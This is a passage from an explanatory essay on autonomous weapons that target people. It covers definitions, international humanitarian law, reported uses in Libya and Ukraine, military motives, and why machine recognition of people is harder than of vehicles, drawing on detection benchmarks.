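# Autonomous weapons that target people: friendly fire, identification and the objections to machines targeting soldiers

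## What it means for a weapon to target people

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades but, landmines aside, have mostly used them against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. An anti-personnel autonomous weapon attacks people directly, which in war mostly means soldiers. Governments have discussed whether to regulate or forbid autonomous weapons since 2014, while armies have been widening the range of targets they give to them. A machine that attacks soldiers may hit its own side's soldiers, which is friendly fire, or people whom the law protects, such as civilians and enemy soldiers who have surrendered or lie wounded.

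### Who selects the target

A common classification comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive classifies weapons by the human operator's role in choosing targets, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, though it may steer itself to them. The usual example is the "fire and forget" missile. A pilot picks out a particular tank, launches the missile, and turns away while it flies itself there. An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Many warships carry a close-in gun of this kind because incoming missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Other autonomous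 weapons operate with nobody watching. Some loitering munitions, explosive drones that circle over an area, dive on any enemy radar they detect there and need no further contact with the soldiers who launched them.

The directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. That seems right, since being able to stop an attack is different from choosing its target, and that ability is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it.

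None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, after the soldier who laid it has left. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore treats mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), whereas the US directive excludes them. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call the broad definition the standard view, since the Pentagon, the ICRC and many of the weapons' critics share it. They also think it is too broad to be much use on its own, because read literally it includes combat dogs and even a propaganda chatbot that picks its own audience. Britain's defence ministry adopted a much narrower definition in 2017. It reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then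 say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. It has since softened that wording.

Diplomats have chosen a definition close to the broad view. In September 2026, at a meeting under the Conventional Weapons Convention, a UN treaty with 128 parties that works by consensus, they agreed on a text that defines "lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). As Lundgren and Wood quote the definition, the weapon must be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", with no intervention by a human operator. But a lethal weapon does not necessarily target people. Lundgren and Wood point out that a system for use only against objects can still kill, for instance when debris from its target falls on a town.

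### The target profile

An autonomous weapon's target profile is the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target. These may be readings of heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. A profile for a submarine, for example, might combine its sonar signature, shape and direction of travel. Once activated, the weapon compares its sensor readings with the profile and attacks only if they match. *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), a briefing from Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, describes the result in the ICRC's words: it is "the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user".

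Suppose a commander sends an anti-personnel autonomous weapon over a kilometre of enemy trench for twenty minutes. The commander has chosen the type of target, the area and the time, but not the man who climbs out of a dugout in the fourteenth minute, and does not know he is there. An artillery officer who shells the same trench cannot name the people in it either, but does choose the spot and the moment, and can check both just before firing. The ICRC writes that users of autonomous weapons "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will set off a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. In a later edition of the same paper, the ICRC (2026) states more bluntly that the user "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck".

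The December 2025 draft by the convention's group of governmental experts, the CCW GGE on LAWS (2025), states that a weapon still falls under the definition when a human operator has set the parameters of the target. One might argue that a human who sets the profile, the area and the time selects the targets and is therefore in charge, but the group did not accept this as a reason to exclude a weapon from the definition.

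The arrangement means the legal judgement has to be made when the weapon is activated. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that begins when a person switches the weapon on, though it concedes that lawyers disagree about when an attack starts. On that view, the commander has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of its use. That is feasible when few things could match the target profile and their legal status will not change in the meantime, as with a radar on a hilltop. A crowd of people moving about a battlefield is among the hardest cases.

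Even opponents of these weapons disagree about how to describe an attack. Stop Killer Robots writes that an algorithm makes the decision to use force. The ICRC, which also wants a ban on machines that target people, insists that a human always makes the decision to attack, because the law binds people and somebody must remain answerable. Both describe the same sequence of events but disagree about which step to call the decision.

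### A person, a crewed vehicle, and a suggestion on a screen

Three arrangements are easy to confuse, because in each of them sensors and software stand somewhere between an officer and a dead soldier.

An anti-personnel autonomous weapon has a target profile that describes human beings. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) provides a test in its draft treaty language, which would forbid weapons that react to "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". The first phrase follows the existing treaty ban on anti-personnel landmines. The second covers a drone that attacks whatever its software classifies as a human figure in a camera image.

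An autonomous weapon designed to attack tanks will kill tank crews, as everyone involved in fielding it knows. Its target is still the tank, which is a materiel target. The target profile describes a vehicle, so an empty tank would match it and a farmer on foot would not. Lundgren and Wood grant that such a weapon can be lethal by design, but they argue that tying it to vehicles and other platforms "greatly alters (and simplifies)" the moral and legal questions, partly because machines are generally more reliable at verifying a platform than at judging whether a person is a combatant.

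The argument weakens as the vehicle becomes more ordinary. Fighters often ride in civilian trucks, and the ICRC warns that an autonomous weapon sent after those trucks could easily strike similar ones carrying fleeing civilians. Although that weapon nominally attacks objects, its user faces much the same difficulty as with a weapon that attacks people, since whether a truck is a target depends on who is using it that day.

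Decision-support software analyses intelligence and proposes targets, which may be particular people, to an officer who decides whether to attack. The ICRC excludes such software from its definition of autonomous weapons, and the US directive does not cover systems that are not weapons. The software may well be wrong about a person, and an officer who approves its proposals after a few seconds' glance may not catch the mistake. Even so, a human has had the chance to consider that particular target and refuse.

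The same reasoning applies to a drone whose pilot selects a soldier on a screen and then lets the drone steer itself for the last part of the flight. The target is a person, but the pilot selected him, so the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon.

### Whom the law allows an army to attack

The law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), rests on the principle of distinction, which allows an army to direct attacks only at lawful targets. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets because of their status as combatants, even when they are eating or asleep. Civilians are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. A soldier who is surrendering, captured, or disabled by wounds or sickness is out of combat (*hors de combat*) and may not be attacked.

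A separate test applies to objects, which are lawful targets when they make an effective contribution to military action and destroying them offers a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars generally meet this test by their nature. A hotel meets it only because of its use, for instance while troops are staying there, and becomes a civilian object again when they leave.

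A tank is military by its build. The features that a sensor detects, such as its shape, are part of what makes it a tank, and if it was a lawful target when the commander activated the weapon, it will very probably be one twenty minutes later. Its build does not establish which side it belongs to, however, so friendly fire is a danger to crews as well as to infantry. A human body has no features that make it military. Whether an army may attack a person depends on the person's allegiance, role and conduct, which a sensor can only infer from things that tend to go with them, such as a uniform, a rifle or a position in a trench. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he means to sell them for his own gain, but if he is stealing them to help the other side, he is taking part in hostilities and is a lawful target while he does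 it. The two thefts could look identical on camera. A soldier's status can also change within seconds, with a wound or a decision to surrender.

### The dispute

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using them would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It would still let armies use other autonomous weapons, within limits, against objects that are military by nature. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) describes the aim as preventing the use of "the most unacceptable ones". Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but puts more weight on human dignity, which it thinks a weapon violates by reducing a person to data. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the autonomous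 targeting of humans a "moral red line" that the world was close to crossing, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

More governments support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons than have called for a ban on those that target people. Around 100 countries supported legally binding rules at the UN talks in November 2026, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The draft text for those talks did not prohibit targeting people, and the ICRC had complained about this omission in August.

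Other governments hold that existing law is enough. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate told the expert group that the text's references to human control "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

The United States has also argued that machines could spare lives. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government said automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". If that holds for attacks on people, a ban would lead to some of the deaths its supporters hope to prevent. But a weapon can only hit the right target if a person or machine has identified it correctly, and identifying people correctly is harder than hitting them.

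## What has been built and used against soldiers, and why armies want it

Since the 2000s, companies have sold weapons that can find a person and aim at him. It is much harder to find a well-documented case of one attacking a soldier without a human making the decision, partly because autonomy leaves few traces. A drone does the same damage whether a pilot flies it into a dugout or it finds the dugout by itself, and often only the side that launched it knows which happened.

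### Sentry guns in Korea and a drone in Libya

One of the best-known early examples is the SGR-A1, a fixed machine gun that the South Korean firm Samsung Techwin unveiled in 2006. It has daylight and thermal cameras and software that detects and follows a moving person. The South Korean army tried it in the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea around 2010. Early press accounts described an automatic mode, but the company denied that the gun could fire on its own and said that a soldier had to give the order. If the company is right, the SGR-A1 in service was never an autonomous weapon, because a person chose whom to shoot. No public report describes it shooting anyone.

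DoDAAM, another South Korean firm, followed in 2010 with the Super aEgis II, a heavier turret that it later sold in the Middle East. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, but that customers feared it would make a mistake and asked for safeguards. The customers' own people would presumably be walking in front of the gun. DoDAAM added a lock that an operator has to open with a password before the gun can shoot.

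The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and has been advertised as having autonomous functions. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems", including the Kargu-2, against the retreating soldiers of the commander Khalifa Haftar a year earlier. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack with no data link to an operator, but it did not explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. Nor did it report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, though newspapers around the world announced the first killing by an autonomous drone. STM, the manufacturer, said that an operator has to choose the target. The case therefore provides very little evidence about whether a person or a machine selected the soldiers as targets.

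### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, publicly described such an attack from the launching side. He told *New Scientist* that about two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut with no link to any pilot and had killed Russian soldiers. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of the drone, in remarks reprinted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The operators had no video either, so they later sent piloted drones to look at the area, and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

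According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, people programmed the quadcopters to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch into what Kokhanovskyy calls "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. People therefore chose the place, the time and the software, and the machine determined everything after that, including whether a shape on its camera was a target. On this description, the distance the drones flew before searching protected Ukrainian soldiers from them, which amounts to treating a whole area as hostile. If a headwind or a navigation fault had made a drone start searching early, nobody could have called it back.

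This would be a deliberate use of an anti-personnel autonomous weapon against soldiers. The account rests on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and was speaking at a press event arranged by a Ukrainian embassy, so he had some reason to make the technology sound formidable. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes confirmation as unlikely because Ukraine's official position is that a human confirms each target. In August 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* still described his statements as the only evidence that soldiers had died this way.

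More evidence may never appear. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon with no data link may leave behind none of the operator logs or video that investigators would ordinarily ask for. The piloted drones that came afterwards could film bodies and a wrecked truck, but their footage could not show what the men had been doing in the seconds before the attack or how many of the ten drones had found anything.

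Still, the story is plausible, because a camera, a small computer and a model that recognises people and trucks were all easy to buy in 2024, and Kokhanovskyy claims a modest result. The test was a one-off. According to Tom's Hardware, an academic whom *New Scientist* consulted inferred that it must have taught the Ukrainians to keep humans involved for military effectiveness. The government's rule against such attacks would explain equally well why the test wasn't repeated.

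### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented deaths from an autonomous drone are those of three civilians. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation, which found that operators had directed the drone to that station and left it to pick its final target on arrival, using software trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and blew up nearby without reaching a tank.

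The evidence is much better than for Bakhmut because there was wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found cameras but no antennas on the drones, and that none of the roughly six drones was transmitting. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and that civilian robots use for vision. The module's memory was not encrypted, so the experts could view the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and code that showed which kinds of object it would attack. The missing antennas are the strongest evidence, since a pilot cannot steer a drone that cannot receive orders.

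Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have a stake in how the story is told. Reporters saw and photographed the modules in two other drones from the attacks, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that the modules were its product. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

The drone's software chose among objects that no operator had seen or singled out, and most people who have examined the case count that as selecting a target, which would make the weapon autonomous in the sense used here. One could object that a person had picked the petrol station and the software only refined the aim, as a guided missile does. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous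 system causing civilian deaths. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts more widely believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop.

Either way, the target profile described an object. No software mistook the student for a soldier or a propane tank, so the strike is not evidence of how well machines recognise people. But it does show that a rule covering only weapons aimed at people would give bystanders little protection. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not have covered this drone. Its proposed limits on other autonomous weapons would have, because a propane tank at a filling station is not military by nature.

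### The V2U and drones said to recognise soldiers

Russia's V2U has been in use for longer, and at the front, where the people near its targets are mostly soldiers. Ukrainian military intelligence first noticed it in September 2024 at a "Tanker Day" event in Kazan, Russia, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). By June 2025 Russian forces were actively using it on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine, according to the agency's findings reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). The agency said the drone's key feature is that it can search for and select targets by itself.

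The V2U is a propeller aircraft about 1.2 metres across. Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons* reports that it can fly for an hour at 60 kilometres an hour. People choose where to send it, load its computer with images of the ground it will cross, and decide in training what it should recognise. After launch it navigates by camera and, if the Ukrainian analysis is right, finds its own target. Its 2.9-kilogram warhead is a shaped charge, a type made for piercing armour, which suggests that its designers had vehicles in mind. It would then be a weapon against materiel targets, though one that also kills crews and people nearby. It is not publicly known whether its target profile also includes people on foot.

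Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concluded that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system in the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured V2Us found a computer able to run vision software but none of the communication parts that a pilot would need. On the battlefield, the drones kept flying through jamming, selected targets independently and used visual markings to stay in groups. Bondar also wrote in that April report that Russia was continuing "despite resulting civilian casualties", which seems to conflict with her description of the July strike as the first documented case. Perhaps the earlier casualties were injuries, or the evidence for them was weaker.

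Others have been more guarded. Long War Journal wrote its whole account in the conditional. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* said that the hardware could identify and attack Ukrainian forces if its makers had trained the models effectively, and expected "a lot of nuance" behind the agency's claim. Examining the drone's parts shows that no human was flying it, but not how often it picks the right target.

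Footage is even weaker evidence that a weapon guided itself. ZALA Aero, the maker of the Russian Lancet, a drone that dives on its target, has claimed hits on fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, and Russian accounts credit the Lancet's AI with guiding the final approach. Bondar reports that Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS the flight path looked like a human pilot's. Another Russian firm, Kronshtadt, has promoted drone swarms since 2021 but has never shown one in combat. Makers tend to overstate autonomy in their marketing, and armies may understate it when they are held to account for using it.

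Two Russian reports from 2026 concern AI that identifies soldiers. In August, a Russian commander with the call sign Balu said that drones near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, were using AI to pick out Ukrainian uniforms, according to RT's *Командир Балу* (2026) ("Commander Balu"). In September, *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* ("Russia has long used such technologies") (Skubei, 2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, had said that Russian AI can recognise a soldier by the weapon he carries and that Ukraine does not yet use this technology on a large scale.

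RT, which published both remarks, is Russian state media. If it relayed the second remark accurately, that one deserves more weight than the first because it concedes something to the enemy. But the same software might only draw a box around a man so that a pilot notices him, or keep a semi-autonomous drone pointed at someone the pilot has already chosen.

### The argument from military need

For decades, the usual argument for autonomous weapons, such as the close-in guns on warships, was that some threats move too fast for human operators. A subsonic anti-ship missile covers its last two kilometres in about seven seconds. The argument did not extend to people, because a soldier on foot needs about twenty minutes to cover the same distance, which gives an officer time to look at him, think and ask someone else. A person, unlike a missile, may also be a civilian or may surrender. On this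 view, armies could have autonomy where they needed it, and they did not need it against infantry.

The war in Ukraine produced a different argument for autonomy, based on a shortage of radio links and pilots. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, describes the continuous link to a human operator as the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. Jamming, hills, distance and the curve of the Earth can all cut that link, and most drones that lose it drift off course or crash. An operator may have ample time to judge a target but no way to send the drone a decision.

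Jamming is a real problem, but there are at least two ways around it that still let a person choose the target. One is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that it trails behind it. Trench Art notes that such drones are as immune to jamming of the control link as the V2U is, and a pilot still sees through the camera. However, the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. The other is to let the pilot select a target while the link still works and have the drone steer itself over the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. Both sides already do this in large numbers. Full autonomy adds something only when the link fails before anyone has seen the target, or when nobody was available to look.

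The second of those conditions may matter more. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of them a month, according to CSIS. Hitting one target with one small drone can take three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. Autonomy would free the pilots and spare the commander a decision for every strike, though the engineer would still be needed. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so even a partial saving on that scale is attractive.

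The targets have changed as well. Drones have made it so dangerous to drive near the front that columns of tanks are now rare there, and attackers often come in twos and threes, on foot or on motorcycles. An autonomous weapon restricted to armoured vehicles would have had plenty to attack in the spring of 2022, but today it might circle until its battery ran out while infantry walked past beneath it. Of the reasons on the list, I think this one pushes armies most directly towards target profiles that describe people. It is also the one that people who argued from speed never anticipated.

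Advocates often add that machines should take the risks soldiers now take. CSIS cites the rescue of two American airmen shot down over Iran in April 2026, which involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. The example supports removing people from the front, but remote control can do that without letting machines choose the targets. In 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and the Russians there surrendered, but The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cautions that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous".

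Fear of falling behind is another reason armies want these weapons. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement and that the United States cannot match that pace by deliberating. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, then requested a budget of roughly $54 billion for the group in fiscal year 2027. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

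Hoskins is probably right about what desperate governments do, but it is less clear whether using autonomous weapons against infantry would help them. Kokhanovskyy says his ten drones hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Meduza reports that the drone in Zaporizhzhia missed its tank and that some of the others failed to detonate. Neither case includes a comparison with piloted drones, which a commander would need to judge whether needing fewer pilots is worth the extra misses.

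### How far fielding had gone by late 2026

In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator to identify the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* had found that AI on the Ukrainian side improved particular functions, such as recognising targets or navigating the last stretch, but did not make whole systems autonomous.

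A year later, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* stated that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that the V2U comes closest, but it also said Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". These statements conflict as written, but they are easier to reconcile if "end-to-end" means a machine that receives only a goal and chooses its own route, target and method of attack. A weapon can fall well short of that and still meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Russia has very probably fielded a weapon that meets this lower standard.

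Meduza reported in August 2026 that machine vision was widely used only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine was also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody had reported deaths from them.

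The technology has spread to larger weapons. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* lists the Geran-4, a Russian drone unveiled in 2026, as able to detect and strike targets on its own. The Insider reports that in August Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin in a new cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. In late November, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons") reported that Russian drones and missiles already navigate without satellites, lock onto targets automatically and carry on after losing contact with the operator. It described drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose their own targets as emerging, citing Ukrainian intelligence.

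Attacks on soldiers make up less of this record than the headlines suggest. Kokhanovskyy's test is the only specific attack in which someone involved says that machines selected and killed soldiers. The V2U may well have killed other soldiers in or beside vehicles. Claims that Russian drones now seek out men by their uniforms or rifles are unconfirmed.

Such weapons will get harder to count because turning one kind into the next mostly requires new software. A drone that locks onto the man its pilot has chosen already carries a camera, a computer and a model that can follow a human figure. Small Wars Journal notes that military institutions write rules for hardware and then buy it, but an update a week later can greatly expand what that hardware does. An inspector who saw the drone before and after the update might notice no difference on the outside.

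## Why a person is harder to recognise than a vehicle

A weapon that attacks people has to turn an image into a label such as "enemy soldier". It may miss a person, mistake a bush for a person, or detect a person but give him the wrong label. Software makes similar mistakes with vehicles, but vehicles are bigger and keep their shape, and some, such as tanks, are recognisably military.

### From image to label

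Military engineers divide the task of working out what an object is into steps, each of which needs a more detailed image than the one before. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) gives the standard terms. Detection means noticing that an object is present. Recognition means placing it in a class, such as "truck" or "man". Identification means describing it as exactly as the observer's knowledge allows, for instance as a pickup truck or a policeman.

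Each step in identifying a vehicle narrows the one before. A T-72 is a tank and a tank is a tracked vehicle, so anyone who can name the model also knows the class. In 2005 the US Army's night-vision laboratory tried to extend these steps to people, because soldiers were increasingly fighting in towns against opponents without tanks. *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005) begins with detection, defined only as seeing something that makes the observer look closer. The observer then decides that it is a human and not a vehicle or an animal. Next he notices headgear, load-carrying equipment or a long object held in two hands. Finally, he works out whether the long object is a rifle, a rake or a shovel, and whether the clothes belong to an infantryman, a police officer, a guard or a civilian.

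Each step can fail in its own way. Detection fails when the person covers too few pixels, hides, or matches the background. Classification fails when a tree stump or an animal has roughly the outline of a person. The later steps depend on small details. A rifle is only a few centimetres thick, so a camera that shows a man clearly may show his rifle as a faint line or not at all.

These steps describe a human observer, who can zoom in, wait or ask a colleague. Most current detection software performs several of these steps at once. A neural network trained on labelled pictures scans the image and draws boxes around parts of it, each with a label and a confidence score. The user sets a threshold, and the program reports only the boxes that score above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, such as bushes labelled as people, but makes the program miss more people. On an autonomous weapon,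 a single box above the threshold may be enough to start an attack.

### The Johnson criteria

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked at a US Army laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, produced the best-known rule for how much detail each step needs. As Donohue describes the method, Johnson moved a target away until trained observers could only just detect it, then put a pattern of bars in the same view and made the bars finer until the observers could no longer tell them apart. He measured the detail they had needed by counting how many pairs of dark and light bars, or line pairs, fitted across the target's smallest dimension. He did the same for the harder tasks. His nine targets were seven vehicles, a howitzer and a standing soldier. On average, the observers needed one line pair to detect a target, four to recognise it and 6.4 to identify it.

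A digital camera needs at least two pixels for a line pair, one for the dark bar and one for the light, so identification takes about 13 pixels across the target. A person is roughly 0.5 metres wide, so each pixel can cover no more than about 4 centimetres. For a tank 2.3 metres high, the limit is about 18 centimetres. The width each pixel covers grows in proportion to distance, so the same camera can identify the tank from about 4.6 times as far away (2.3 ÷ 0.5).

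Suppose each pixel in a camera's image covers 10 centimetres at one kilometre. By Johnson's averages, an observer using that camera could detect a person at 2,500 metres, recognise the shape as a person at about 625, and identify him at about 390. The distances for the tank are 11.5, 2.9 and 1.8 kilometres. Between 625 and 390 metres, the observer can see that there is a person but not what sort of person, and a weapon whose target profile required only a human figure could attack him at that range.

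The ratio depends on the figures used. Johnson found that identifying a soldier took 8 line pairs and identifying a tank took 6 or 7, which would raise the ratio to between five and six. The camera maker Axis treats a person's critical dimension as 0.75 metres, which would lower it to about three. A drone looking straight down has more difficulty identifying people, because it sees little more than a standing man's head and shoulders, while a tank is over three metres wide.

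The distances are less reliable than the ratio, which comes mostly from the sizes of a tank and a man. Johnson did not publish his raw data or describe the backgrounds. In 1974 he and a colleague explained that the values correspond to a 50 per cent chance of success, so the observer would fail about half the time at 390 metres. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, concludes that the original criteria no longer reflect what researchers know about the effects of weather and scenery. The criteria also describe human vision, and a neural network may do better or worse with the same pixels.

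The NATO standard for rating thermal cameras used the front of a battle tank as its target. *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects* (2012) called this out of date because armies now wanted to identify people. A range calculated for the tank greatly overstates how far away the camera can identify infantry.

### Posture, cover, clothing and heat

A soldier is smaller than a tank and also changes shape more. The tank's hull looks much the same throughout, whereas the soldier may stand, crawl, curl up in a hole or carry another man on his back. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 150 papers, traces the basic difficulty to the flexible human body and to the variety of clothes, builds and movements. Recognition is harder still from above, because people appear at angles that are rare in ordinary photographs,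 and haze, rain, poor light and camera movement all blur a figure that may be only a few pixels across.

Cover hides a person more easily than a vehicle. A tree trunk or doorway can conceal most of a person, leaving only an arm and half a helmet visible to the software, while a tank behind the same tree sticks out on both sides. Crews hide tanks under nets and branches, but soldiers wear their camouflage, so it stays with them when they move.

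A thermal camera helps when a body is warmer than its surroundings, as on a cold night. On a hot afternoon the ground may be as warm as the soldier, which makes him hard to see. A tank that has been running stands out more because its engine and exhaust are hot, though a parked one cools down. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), one common detector's score fell from 0.84 to 0.52 on images with a tag that apparently stands for thermal crossover, when target and background are about equally warm. The share of targets it missed rose from 31 to 70 per cent. Those targets were small drones, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well a detector would find people.

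A microphone can also pick up the sound of a vehicle's engine, but a person on foot makes very little noise, and a drone's own propellers would drown out most of it.

Keeping still may be a soldier's best protection against detection. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested small detectors for search-and-rescue drones on video of a trail at the edge of some trees. From 117 metres up, the better detector had a walking person among its 16 strongest detections in up to 92 per cent of frames. For a person in earth-coloured clothes who stayed still, filmed from 30 to 117 metres up, the figure was between 0 and 7.5 per cent. The test covered one site and very few people, but the gap is large, and those people were not trying to hide.

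Other methods can find people who keep still. Venkat and Anjali describe an earlier experiment in which Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber combined thermal images from along a drone's flight path to see through foliage, and found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest with one false alert. The people stayed still and were warmer than the ground. The drone flew about 35 metres up at one metre per second, so soldiers would probably have shot it down.

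### What measurements from the air show

Several recent papers report separate results for people and vehicles in the same aerial images. Most use VisDrone, a public collection of drone pictures from 14 Chinese cities, in which 68 per cent of the labelled objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more of the objects present and raises fewer false alarms. In the results below, a detection counts as correct if the area shared by its box and the true box is at least half the total area the two cover.

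*DroneScan-YOLO* (Bellec, 2026) compares a standard detector with an improved one that works on images with twice the resolution in each direction. *A text-guided vision model for enhanced recognition of small instances* (2026) reports results for a different detector. The VisDrone dataset classes people who are standing or walking as pedestrians and puts people in other postures, such as sitting, in a separate class.

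| Object | Bellec, standard | Bellec, improved | *A text-guided vision model for enhanced recognition of small instances* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Bus | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Truck | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Pedestrian | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Person in another posture | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

All three detectors score far higher on cars than on people. Scores are lower for people who are not upright than for pedestrians, which fits the point about posture, though other things such as crowding may contribute. The extra resolution improved detection of pedestrians more than of cars, as one would expect if size were much of the problem. The improved detector still missed 37 per cent of pedestrians, down from 62 per cent.

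Trucks are much bigger than people yet score no better than pedestrians, so size alone does not explain the scores. One likely reason is that trucks are rare. The test images behind the last column contain 14,064 cars and 8,844 pedestrians but only 750 trucks, and a detector learns less about objects it has few examples of. Trucks also look like vans from above. A vehicle is therefore easier to recognise when it is both large and common in the images, and an army could not assume that its software would recognise an unusual vehicle better than a person.

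If a drone is following a man and loses sight of him behind a building, it has to determine whether the man who comes out on the other side is the same one. *VisDrone-ReID* (2026) tested how well four models could find other images of the same pedestrian or car in a large set. The models scored between 51 and 64 per cent for pedestrians and between 66 and 78 per cent for cars, and each did at least 12 percentage points worse on pedestrians.

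None of those images shows a battlefield. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, a group from European research institutes and defence firms, ran a closer test in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026). They filmed people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks and armoured personnel carriers, at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway, in rain and snow and partly behind trees. The images contain 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 labelled vehicles. The group then ran eight families of publicly available detectors, none trained on military images, on this footage.

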